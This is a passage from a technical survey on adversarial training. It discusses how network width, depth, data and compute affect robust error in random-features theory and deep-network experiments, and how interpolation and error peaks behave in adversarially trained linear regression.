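| 1/3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 1.53 |
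| 30 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

At ε = 1, training returns θ = 0 until N/n reaches about 0.37, because any nonzero weights in a narrower network reduce the training residuals by less than the attack adds. Beyond that point, the gradient gets longer as width increases. With more features, more combinations happen to match the labels of these particular training inputs, so a gradient of the same length removes more of the training residual, and training produces a longer gradient as a result.

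This lowers the training loss, but the chance matches do not carry over to new inputs, where the attacker still exploits the whole gradient. As N/n rises from 1/3 to 3, robust training error falls from 1.00 to 0.55, while robust test error rises from 1.00 to 1.51. Clean error falls by more than half over the same range, so the added features would appear to help in a test without an attacker.

At ε = 0.5, the attack is weak enough that some added width lowers robust error, which reaches a minimum of 0.92 near N/n = 3 and then rises above 1. The improvement is small, and even at its best width the network does much worse than the true linear predictor, which has a robust error of 0.25 at the same ε when responses are noiseless.

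### The published curves

Hassani and Javanmard plotted robust error against N/n for several budgets and noise levels, mostly at n/d = 3. Without noise, robust error was lowest at a finite N/n above 1 for budgets up to 0.5, and it rose at larger widths. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happened for budgets up to 0.05.

For attack budgets of 1 and above, at all three plotted noise levels, robust error rose with width to a peak at some N/n above 1 and then fell. It stayed above 1 + τ², the error of a network that ignores its input. The peak moved to larger N/n as the budget grew, much as error peaks shift in linear regression. In the 2022 slides *Overparametrization and Robustness*, Hassani marks zero as the best width at ε = 1.

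At ε close to zero, they found the double descent familiar from ordinary training. Error peaks at N/n = 1, where the network can just fit every label, then falls again as width grows, and they report the lowest error at infinite width. They used a very small positive ε for this curve because setting it to exactly zero was numerically unstable.

A weak attacker can also make width harmful when data are plentiful. At ε = 0.1 with noiseless responses, the paper describes robust error as rising over the whole range of N/n once n/d is 100 or more. The error is 1 at zero width, so it must fall before it rises. At n/d = 100, though, the network already has as many features as input dimensions at N/n = 0.01, so this drop is very close to the left edge of the plot. The limiting equations then give a rise in robust error from about 0.08 at N/n = 1 to 0.72 at N/n = 10. In another plot with the same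 ε, the best width was below N/n = 1 whenever n/d was at least 10.

The formulas were checked against simulated networks trained by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, with d = 100, n = 300 and a noise variance of 0.5. Averages over repeated runs were close to the theoretical curves at attack budgets from nearly zero to 2. Because the proof's error bound shrinks slowly, these simulations are better evidence than the proof that the formulas describe networks of moderate size. The simulated data satisfied the model's assumptions, so the agreement doesn't show whether the formulas hold for photographs.

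### Why very wide networks lose the signal

The last rows of the table show a different effect from the one around N/n = 3. The gradient now shrinks, but clean error rises towards 1 because the network no longer uses the true linear rule.

When N exceeds n, many weight vectors fit every training label exactly. Their residuals are zero, so their adversarial training loss is ε²G². Among these fits, the loss is therefore lowest for the one with the shortest gradient. Ordinary gradient descent started from zero instead converges to the fit with the shortest weight vector θ.

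These two fits differ completely in a very wide network. Producing a linear part v requires weights with a squared length of about 4‖v‖²d/N, which is close to zero when N is large. A preference for short θ therefore does not prevent the network from learning the linear rule, and its predictions match those of ridge regression with a penalty of 0.36d. At infinite width, with n/d = 3 and no noise, the clean error is about 0.03.

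A short gradient is harder to combine with the linear rule, because v adds ‖v‖² to G² whatever the width. The remainder is much cheaper. With N far above n and d, it can reproduce every training label by itself with a squared gradient length of only

G² ≈ 2.75(1 + τ²)n/N.

As N/n grows, the training loss can therefore approach zero, which forces the gradient towards zero. Both v and θ approach zero, and the network's output on new inputs is close to zero. Its clean and robust errors approach 1 + τ² for any fixed perturbation budget above zero.

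The function can fit the training data perfectly with such small slopes because random inputs in high dimension lie about √(2d) apart, while the attacker can move each one only by ε. It can reach the correct label near each training input and return to zero in between without ever being steep.

Infinite width is therefore best near ε = 0 only when training without an attacker. With even a tiny positive attack budget, the exact minimiser approaches the zero function as width grows. Gradient descent would approach this minimiser very slowly, because the difference in training loss between exact fits is proportional to ε². Hassani and Javanmard report finite best widths for small budgets, which is consistent with this account.

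Hassani and Javanmard's result is compatible with work that seems to recommend large networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj showed that a two-layer network can fit its training data smoothly only if it has enough parameters. In Hassani and Javanmard's summary, the network's steepest slope must be at least of order √(nd/N) for inputs of length 1. Rescaled to inputs of length √d, this becomes √(n/N), which depends on width in the same way as the formula above. Extra parameters make a smooth exact fit possible, but such a fit can still predict badly on new inputs. Hassani and Javanmard also doubt that interpolating the training data helps robustness.

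### Assumptions behind the result

The target is linear, so a network with many features per input dimension can represent it well, and the best robust predictor is linear too. Extra features give training more ways to match the labels but barely improve the network's ability to predict. Even if the target were nonlinear, a random-features network would learn only a linear function in this limit, because the Gaussian replacement turns the nonlinear part of the features into noise. Testing whether extra width can capture enough nonlinear structure to outweigh its harm would require a different limit, with far more examples per dimension, or features that training can change.

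Because the first layer is frozen, the new directions are unrelated to the signal β. If the first layer were trained, its features could align with β, and neither the Gaussian replacement nor the simple gradient formula would then apply without changes. This is the main reason to be cautious about extending the result to deep networks. However, Hassani and Javanmard say their theory agrees with experiments by Wu and colleagues, in which wider deep networks were often less stable under perturbations.

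The budgets of 1 and above are also very large relative to the signal. Even with unlimited data and no noise, the best linear predictor at a budget of 1 has a robust error of about 0.90, only a tenth lower than predicting zero. With a noise variance of 0.5, no linear predictor does better than predicting zero once ε exceeds about 1.02. The curves for strong attackers therefore come from problems with little or nothing to learn. The rise at ε = 0.1 is more informative, since accurate robust prediction is possible there.

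Tuning could probably prevent most of the damage. A sufficiently strong ridge penalty shrinks the network to zero, so the best penalty would give a robust error of at most 1 + τ² at every width. Raising the training budget far enough above the test budget would do the same. The finding that adversarial training is worse than ignoring the input therefore depends on using neither remedy. The published curves do not show whether robust error would still rise with width under the best penalty. The proof already includes a small ridge term, which Hassani and Javanmard send to zero at the end, so keeping it looks like one of the easier extensions.

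Later work has obtained more favourable results. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* proves that, under idealized conditions, adversarial training can reach the lowest possible robust error in networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks (2024)* proves that, for a suitable data distribution, adversarially trained networks can interpolate noisy training data and still generalise well under attack. These results don't contradict the random-features theorem, because their assumptions differ, but they show that fitting the training data with a large network does not always ruin robust error.

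## Width, depth and robust error in adversarially trained deep networks

In the random-features model, extra width can raise robust error while clean error falls. Larger adversarially trained deep networks had lower robust error in most experiments that varied network size, though the reductions were often small.

### Early experiments on capacity

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) brought adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their larger networks were generally more robust, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. They trained against single-step attacks, which gives little protection against stronger ones, so their result is mainly of historical interest.

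Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD and also found that larger networks are more robust. They argued that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between classes because the network must correctly label every point near an image, not just the image itself. On MNIST, their smallest convolutional network gave every image the same label after training against PGD, although it was accurate after standard training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they made a ResNet ten times wider, which multiplies its parameters by about a hundred. Clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

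*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) studied depth on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack picked a class at random for each image and used 2,000 PGD steps to try to force that label. This is easier to resist than an attack that accepts any wrong label. A 152-layer ResNet reached 39.2% accuracy under this attack, and a 338-layer one scored 2.4 points higher. Accuracy kept improving up to 638 layers, whereas standard training gains little from extra layers at such depths.

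The mix of training images mattered more than depth. When Xie and Yuille trained the 152-layer network on clean and attacked images together, its robust accuracy was only 20.9%. They traced this to batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using averages over each batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different averages, and normalising the two kinds separately brought robust accuracy back to 38.3%. Comparing networks of different sizes can therefore mislead if they also differ in their training images or normalisation.

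In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied the width and depth of WideResNets, which are ResNets with extra channels in each layer. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic number of channels. With additional unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their WideResNet-70-16 reached 65.88% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists 62.8% for their WideResNet-28-10, so robust accuracy rose three points with about seven times as many parameters.

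Those accuracies are no longer close to the best. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, a record at the time. The network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic.

### Clean accuracy and perturbation stability

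The most direct challenge to the idea that size helps came from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. Most of their experiments used TRADES, which chooses the network that minimises

average over i of [ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ].

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term penalises wrong predictions on clean images. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises any change in the output under attack and does not depend on the labels.

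Wu and colleagues also introduced perturbation stability, the share of test images whose predicted label, correct or not, stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and stability falls during training as the network learns to tell images apart. Robust accuracy is the share of images whose predictions are both correct and stable.

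The networks were 34-layer WideResNets with width factors of 1, 5 and 10, trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The upper half of the table uses λ = 6, the value that earlier work had chosen on a smaller network. The lower half uses the λ that gave the highest robust accuracy for each width. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy (%) | Perturbation stability (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
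|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 73.78 | 71.92 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 12 | 81.59 | 72.00 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 18 | 82.21 | 72.04 | 56.43 |

As width increased at λ = 6, clean accuracy rose and stability fell. From width factor 1 to 5, clean accuracy gained much more than stability lost, and robust accuracy rose by 6.6 points. From factor 5 to 10, clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

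When λ was tuned separately for each width, robust accuracy rose with each increase in width. The best λ was larger for wider networks, and stability at the best λ was almost exactly 72% at all three widths. Wider networks therefore had higher clean accuracy at the same level of stability. Reusing the small network's λ lowered the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.25 points and hid most of the benefit of its size.

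Tuning λ separately for every large network takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues developed a method that adjusts it during training. They first tune a narrow network and record the ratio of its clean loss to its stability penalty. While a wider network trains, the method raises or lowers λ to keep that ratio. It set λ to 9.1, 14.4 and 16.4 for the three widths and matched the robust accuracy of manual tuning. For the widest network, it used about a quarter of the computation that manual tuning required.

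Larger λ also helped wide networks on CIFAR-100. With the best λ among 6, 12 and 18, robust accuracy was 24.3%, 31.6% and 33.0% at the three widths. The CIFAR-10 result also holds under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With extra unlabelled images and the automatic method, doubling the width of a WideResNet-28-10 raised its accuracy under this attack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

### What the fall in stability measures

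Wu and colleagues concluded that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. Their figures for TRADES do not quite support this, because perturbation stability also counts images that the network misclassifies before any attack.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under attack. At λ = 6, this share was 62.7%, 64.5% and 63.8% at width factors 1, 5 and 10, so it was slightly higher in the wider networks. Between 87% and 91% of misclassified images kept the same wrong label under attack, probably because PGD is designed to move predictions away from the true label, which doesn't require replacing one wrong label with another.

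A network that makes fewer clean errors has fewer of these very stable wrong predictions, so its measured stability falls. If both shares had stayed at the narrowest network's values, the increase in clean accuracy alone would have lowered stability by about 2.4 points between width factors 1 and 10. The measured drop under TRADES was 2.1 points, so the increase in clean accuracy can account for all of it.

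Plain adversarial training gives better evidence for a real loss of stability. Wu and colleagues varied its strength by writing the loss as the clean loss plus λ times the increase caused by the attack, so that λ = 1 is the usual method. At λ = 1, as width increased, the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from 62.1% to 59.3% and then to 58.5%, while robust accuracy was 48.0%, 50.9% and 50.1%. Tuning λ again restored the advantage of width, with best robust accuracies of 49.2%, 54.4% and 55.8%. The widest network did best at λ = 2, the largest value tried, so a larger value might have helped it more.

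To explain the drop in stability, Wu and colleagues proved that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at most of order √(mH) for a network of width m and depth H. The proof assumes that the weights stay close to their random starting values. They attributed the lower stability of wider networks to the growth of this bound with m, but an upper bound can grow while the gradient itself does not, and this one does not depend on λ. More informative evidence comes from their measurements during TRADES training on CIFAR-10, where the largest input gradients found by the attack were generally longer in wider networks.

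### How far this supports the random-features result

Hassani and Javanmard describe these findings as aligned with their theory. In the random-features model at large perturbation budgets, increasing width at first lowers clean error and increases the norm of the input gradient. Width has similar effects in deep networks under plain adversarial training.

However, the experiments give little support to the theory's main claim, which is about robust error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the gain in clean accuracy usually outweighed any loss of stability, so robust accuracy rose with width. The clearest exception, a 0.75-point drop between width factors 5 and 10 under plain adversarial training, disappears when λ is tuned.

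The networks are also hard to place on the theoretical curve. They have about 0.5, 12 and 46 million parameters, or roughly 9, 230 and 920 per training image. In the random-features model, robust error can rise or fall with width at these ratios, depending on the budget and on n/d. In both settings a wider network may need stronger regularisation, but the experiments do not show that a properly regularised wide network is less robust than a narrower one.

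### Where the extra parameters go

Total parameter count does not show how a network distributes its capacity. A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, each with a coarser grid and more channels than the one before. In a 34-layer WideResNet, the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that reducing capacity in a network's last stage can improve robustness. They also found that adding parameters does not always help, and that networks with the same number of parameters can differ in robustness. Removing parameters from one stage is a different experiment from making every layer narrower. The random-features model has only one layer whose width can change, so it does not predict which stage should shrink.

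*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proposed a rule for increasing depth and width together, in which the best depth-to-width ratio is 7 to 3. It also redesigned the basic block of layers, which raised robust accuracy by about three points over the standard WideResNet block at several model sizes. Gowal and colleagues gained as much from a sevenfold increase in parameters.

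### How slowly robustness grows with compute

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) examined how much a larger computing budget improves robust accuracy. The study covered 320 networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, from a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million parameters to a WideResNet-70-16 with 266 million. The networks also differed in loss, activation function, number of attack steps, length of training and whether a million synthetic images were used.

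The researchers divided the range of training costs into 19 intervals, took the most robust network in each, and fitted a power law:

robust accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01.

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A network at 60% accuracy would gain 1.4 percentage points. The fit was moderate, with an R² of 0.76.

This curve combines the effects of larger networks, longer training and stronger training attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of size. Size mattered more when the synthetic images were available. Without them, robust accuracy depended heavily on the loss function and on whether the final network used weights averaged over training.

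The study's best network reached 60.14% accuracy under AutoAttack. When the researchers followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, they got only 59.92%, despite checking the code and settings. Unexplained differences between implementations can therefore affect accuracy more than a tenfold increase in compute.

### Scaling model and data together

Bartoldson and colleagues separated the contributions of model size and data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10-style images from several generators. The budget was always 8/255. They fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula that, for perfectly realistic training images, becomes

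L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/n^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and n the number of images. The loss is the TRADES loss, so it combines clean and attacked performance. Doubling N reduces the first term by about 15%, and doubling n reduces the second by about the same percentage. The last term remains however large both become.

The researchers measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which is zero when generated images match real ones in their overall statistics. Even their best generator had a distance of 1.65, which lowers the constant from 9.89 to about 7.5 and raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.56. The robust accuracies below come from the fitted formula for this generator and the researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy. They are accuracies against 40-step PGD, which are about one point higher than those against AutoAttack.

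| Parameters | 5 million images | 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 60% | 69% |
| 316 million | 63% | 71% |

Making the network six times as large adds about two and a half points with either amount of data, and using twenty times as many images adds about eight. The formula adds a term for size to a term for data, so it cannot represent a larger network doing worse at fixed n. Its close fit to the measured losses is evidence that no large effect of this kind occurred.

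The training runs had between 0.06 and 63 parameters per image, and they also showed no sign of the error peak that the random-features model has when parameters and examples are about equal in number and the attack is very weak. Small networks trained on very large datasets did worse than the formula predicts, so Bartoldson and colleagues left them out of the main fit, but including them hardly changed the constants.

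Extra width harms the random-features model by helping it match the labels of a fixed training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used nearly every training image only once, so their network had little opportunity to fit the quirks of individual images, and this cause of harm was largely absent.

### When a larger network is worse for the same cost

Larger networks can still perform worse than smaller ones when compute is fixed. Training in these experiments took close to 7,822 × N × n arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × n for ordinary training of language models. Finding the perturbations and computing the TRADES loss increase the computation per training step about ninefold. Most of the remaining difference arises because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the image.

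For a given amount of compute, a larger network therefore has to train on fewer images. When the fitted loss is minimised at a fixed product N × n, the best number of parameters N grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images n grows as compute to the power 0.52. With four times the compute, the best choice is roughly twice the parameters and twice the images.

The previous best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%, from a network with 267 million parameters. The formula implied that this network was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more than three times as many images, and it reached 71.59%. This result does not support the random-features prediction, which assumes a fixed number of examples, because the smaller network did better by training on more images.

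The same reasoning explains why their best network did much better than the earlier power law in compute predicts. By their formula, it took about 34 times as much compute as the WideResNet-70-16 that Debenedetti and colleagues trained, assuming that each of that WideResNet's epochs covered 50,000 images. With an exponent of 0.01, that much extra compute would raise robust accuracy from 59.9% to only about 62%, but the network reached 73.7%. Much of the difference probably comes from training on hundreds of millions of images instead of one million, and from better generators and training settings.

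### A predicted ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and perfectly realistic data, the formula gives a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With the best generator in the study, the limit is about 84%. These limits depend on extrapolating well beyond the measured losses. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted another formula, whose minimum loss is 0.52 for perfect data, which would put the 90% limit nearer 87%.

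To see what might cause the remaining errors, three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have labelled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study used their judgements and GPT-4's to classify 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, because these no longer clearly showed an object of the original class, and some looked like a different class.

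A budget of 8/255 can therefore sometimes change what an image shows. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than this, but an attacked image need not resemble any image in the dataset. The figure from human participants is only a rough estimate. They were about 25 percentage points more accurate on the clean versions but still made mistakes, so some of their errors came from images that were hard to recognise before the attack.

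Under this forecast, larger networks continue to help, but reaching this human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times the roughly 10²¹ used for the record network.

### Language models

Attacks on language models change the text instead of adding a small numerical perturbation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses an attack called greedy coordinate gradient, which searches for ten tokens (words or word fragments) to append to the input so that the model misclassifies it. The paper measures the attack success rate, which is the share of examples classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies after it. Unlike perturbation stability, this measure leaves out examples that the model already gets wrong.

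Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On a film-review task, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (nearly 12 billion). On spam detection, however, it succeeded more often as models grew from about 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models in repeated rounds, each with 1,000 clean and attacked examples. Further rounds brought the attack success rate below 5% for models of every size. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds but needed more compute overall, because each round used more. Those that were more robust at the start stayed ahead, but their lead did not grow. Larger models were also more robust when the attacker inserted the tokens near the end of the text rather than at the very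 end, but models of every size remained vulnerable to tokens placed at the beginning.

These models had far more parameters than adversarial training examples, and the larger ones were no less robust after the same number of rounds. But they began adversarial training with features learned from about 300 billion tokens, whereas the features in the random-features model contain no information about the task.

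*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reported that adversarial training made document-search models more robust at every size tested, and that with adversarial training their robustness followed a smooth scaling law in model size and amount of data.

The relationship between size and robustness is less regular in models without adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three models that score text quality, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that inserted sentences worked better against larger models. As far as the researchers knew, none of the models had undergone adversarial training, so the result does not test the random-features prediction.

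*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size lowered attack success by about 13 points. This is weak evidence on this question because most of the models were not adversarially trained. The attacks also had no access to the model and used visible changes of unlimited size, such as geometric masks. Larger models tended to have more training data, and the models differed in architecture and training method.

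### Why fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters

One theoretical result seems to favour large networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the steepness of any model that fits noisy training data too closely. Suppose that n inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and that the labels contain noise. If a model with N parameters fits the labels more closely than the true rule does, its steepest slope must be at least of order

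√(nd/N),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the bound already given for two-layer networks, but it also covers deep ones, provided that the weights are not extremely large. A model with a slope of order one needs about nd parameters, whereas about n are usually enough to fit the labels with no limit on steepness.

The argument compares how unlikely a smooth fit is with how many functions the model can represent. On a high-dimensional sphere, the values of a function with slope at most L typically differ from their average by only about L/√d. To fit the noise, the function must deviate by much more than this, in the right direction, at many training points. For one function chosen in advance, the probability of this shrinks like exp(−c · nd/L²), for some constant c. A model with N parameters can represent roughly exp(N) distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms. We can expect one of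 them to fit only if N is at least of order nd/L², which means L must be at least of order √(nd/N).

For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million if d is the number of pixel values, but only 1.4 million if d is the dimension of about 28 estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. The theorem also does not specify the constant factor, so a practitioner cannot use it to decide how large a network to train.

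The law is consistent with the random-features result because it bounds the slope of models that fit the noise, not their robust error. A model with a small slope can still predict badly on new inputs.

A robust model also need not fit the noise. In the Gaussian regression problem, the true vector θ₀ has only d parameters, and its slope does not grow with n. Because θ₀ leaves the label noise as error, the law does not restrict it. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a model may have to give up some accuracy on the training points to be robust near them.

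Deep networks trained for many epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images can fit them all, even under attack, so the law may matter for them. But CIFAR-10 labels contain little noise, which weakens the bound. The law does not explain why larger networks did better in the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues. Those networks trained on each image about once, so their robust accuracy stayed far from perfect and they did not need to interpolate their data.

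## Fitting the perturbed training data: error peaks and robust overfitting

The solvable models predict that when linear regression fits its training data closely, clean error peaks at an intermediate number of dimensions per example (d/n), and that a larger perturbation budget during training moves the peak to a higher d/n. They also predict that stopping a linear model short of an exact fit lowers its robust error, even when the labels contain no noise.

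### How a larger budget moves the peak

Without an attacker, clean error in linear regression follows a double-descent curve that peaks at d/n = 1, where fitting the noise exactly requires very large coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues plotted the same curve for adversarial training and found that the peak remained but moved to larger d/n as the attacker's budget grew.

They did not list the peak positions or explain the shift. Solving the model's limiting equations numerically, with signal and noise both set to one, gives the following values.

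| Training budget | d/n at the peak | Clean error at the peak | Training points fitted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | all |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 3.7 | about 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | about 75% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | about 80% |

The peak also gets lower. A predictor that ignores its input has a clean error of 2, so at a budget of 1 the peak is barely visible.

The shift occurs because adversarial training penalizes long vectors. An exact fit leaves no residuals, so its adversarial training loss is ε²‖θ‖². At d/n = 1.1, the shortest exact fit has a length of about 3.3, which gives a loss of 2.7 at a budget of 0.5. The zero vector has a loss of only 2, so training does not return the exact fit. At d/n = 2, there are many more exact fits, and the shortest has a length of 1.2 and a loss of less than 0.4. A larger budget increases the penalty for a given length, so training needs more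 dimensions per example before it returns a close fit.

Training moves gradually from a loose fit to an exact one, fitting some points exactly while leaving residuals on others. This happens because the worst-case loss (|r| + ε‖θ‖)² has a kink at r = 0, so removing even a tiny residual lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the residual's size. At a budget of 0.5, training fits 27% of the points exactly at d/n = 1, 74% at the peak and 87% at d/n = 2.

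Ribeiro and colleagues proved when the fit becomes exact at every point. For d above n, the shortest exact fit minimises the adversarial training loss if and only if the budget is at or below a threshold that they compute from the data. For an ℓ2 budget and Gaussian inputs, the threshold is approximately

(d/n − 1) · ‖θ̂‖ / (largest leave-one-out error).

Here θ̂ is the shortest exact fit, and a leave-one-out error is the error that the shortest exact fit to all but one training example makes on the example left out. With 1,000 examples and the same signal and noise, the threshold is about 0.13 at d/n = 1.5, 0.23 at d/n = 2 and 0.55 at d/n = 5. At a budget of 0.5, training therefore doesn't fit the last few points until d/n reaches about 4.5, well beyond the peak at 1.7. Javanmard and colleagues describe the moving peak as a shift in the interpolation threshold, but clean error peaks when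 training fits most, but not all, of the points.

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) points out that ridge regression has no such threshold, because it reaches an exact fit only as its penalty goes to zero. Even below the threshold, the adversarially trained regression model fits only the unperturbed points exactly. Under attack, every residual is still ε‖θ‖, so the adversarial loss cannot reach zero unless θ does. A classifier can fit the perturbed training set completely, because it only has to put each perturbed point on the correct side of its boundary.

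### Why an exact fit can hurt without label noise

Fitting noisy labels exactly can make a predictor fragile, but Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) found in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that exact fits have higher robust error than regularised ones even with noiseless labels. In their regression setting, the inputs are independent Gaussians, the responses are exactly x·θ₀, and the dimension d exceeds the number of samples n. They trained the minimum-norm exact fit and ridge regression without an adversary, then tested both against only perturbations orthogonal to θ₀, which leave the true response unchanged.

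They left out adversarial training because the usual version prevents an exact fit to the perturbed data. Restricting the training perturbations to directions orthogonal to θ₀ would not help, because the restriction would reveal the direction of θ₀ and training would then recover it.

With no noise, the minimum-norm exact fit equals θ₀ in every direction that the training inputs cover and is zero in the rest. A ridge penalty λ shrinks the fit in the covered directions, where it was already correct, and leaves it at zero in the others, so the penalty can only raise clean error.

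Robust error also depends on the component of the fit orthogonal to θ₀, because the attacker can exploit only that component. The exact fit has an orthogonal component because projecting θ₀ onto the covered directions changes its direction. A small penalty λ shrinks this component by an amount proportional to λ but raises clean error only in proportion to λ², because the exact fit has no error in the covered directions. Some positive penalty therefore lowers robust error at any test budget above zero.

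The next table gives the values from their formula at a test budget of 0.4, with the penalty that minimises robust error.

| d/n | Clean error, exact fit | Clean error, ridge | Robust error, exact fit | Robust error, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

The gain is modest. Still, a predictor that always outputs zero has a robust error of 1, and at d/n = 5 the exact fit does worse than that under attack, while ridge regression does slightly better.

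Donhauser and colleagues found a larger effect in classification, this time with adversarial training. They minimised the logistic loss under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, with eight times as many dimensions as training examples, correct labels and a true rule that used only one coordinate. Both robust and clean error rose when they reduced the ridge penalty well past the point where the model fitted every attacked training example, or when they ran gradient descent for too long.

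Regularisation lowers clean error here because the penalty changes the direction of the learned vector. With a weak penalty, training ends up maximising the margin of the worst-classified example. In high dimension, this means spreading weight over many coordinates to give every example a large enough margin. With a strong penalty, the weights stay small and the logistic loss is almost linear, so training maximises the average margin instead. It can then fit a few examples badly and concentrate on the coordinate that matters. Donhauser and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, supported by simulations in which sparser vectors had lower robust error.

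They also tested the prediction by training neural networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart. To remove doubtful labels, they first discarded every image that took any of three trial networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Stopping training early still gave higher robust accuracy than training to convergence.

### What label noise adds

With noisy labels, the harm does not depend on which exact fit training finds. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a lower bound for every estimator that passes within a distance δ of all the noisy responses. The true function is smooth, the number of dimensions is fixed, and the attacker can move a test input by up to r. The bound contains the best error that any estimator can achieve, plus the average over test inputs of

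E[ max over training points within reach of (|noise| − δ)₊² ],

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero.

This term arises because an estimator that fits a training point also reproduces its noise, and the attacker can move the test input to the training point within reach that has the largest noise. Fitting the noise can have little effect on clean error, because an estimator may follow the true function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy value only in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point. Earlier work had shown that such exact fits reach the best possible rate for clean error.

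Suppose 1,000 inputs are drawn uniformly at random from the interval from 0 to 1. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.001 has at least one training point within reach about 86% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, about 20 points are within reach, and the largest of their 20 noise values is typically about twice the noise's standard deviation. More data thus makes an exact fit less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

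Photographs are probably too sparse for this exact mechanism at the usual budgets, since Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are several times the budget apart. However, a network that memorises a wrong label may also change its output for inputs well away from that image. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that when networks fitted randomly assigned labels, error under PGD rose sharply as the share of these labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. Early stopping reduced the damage by preventing the networks from memorising the wrong labels.

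### Robust overfitting and early stopping

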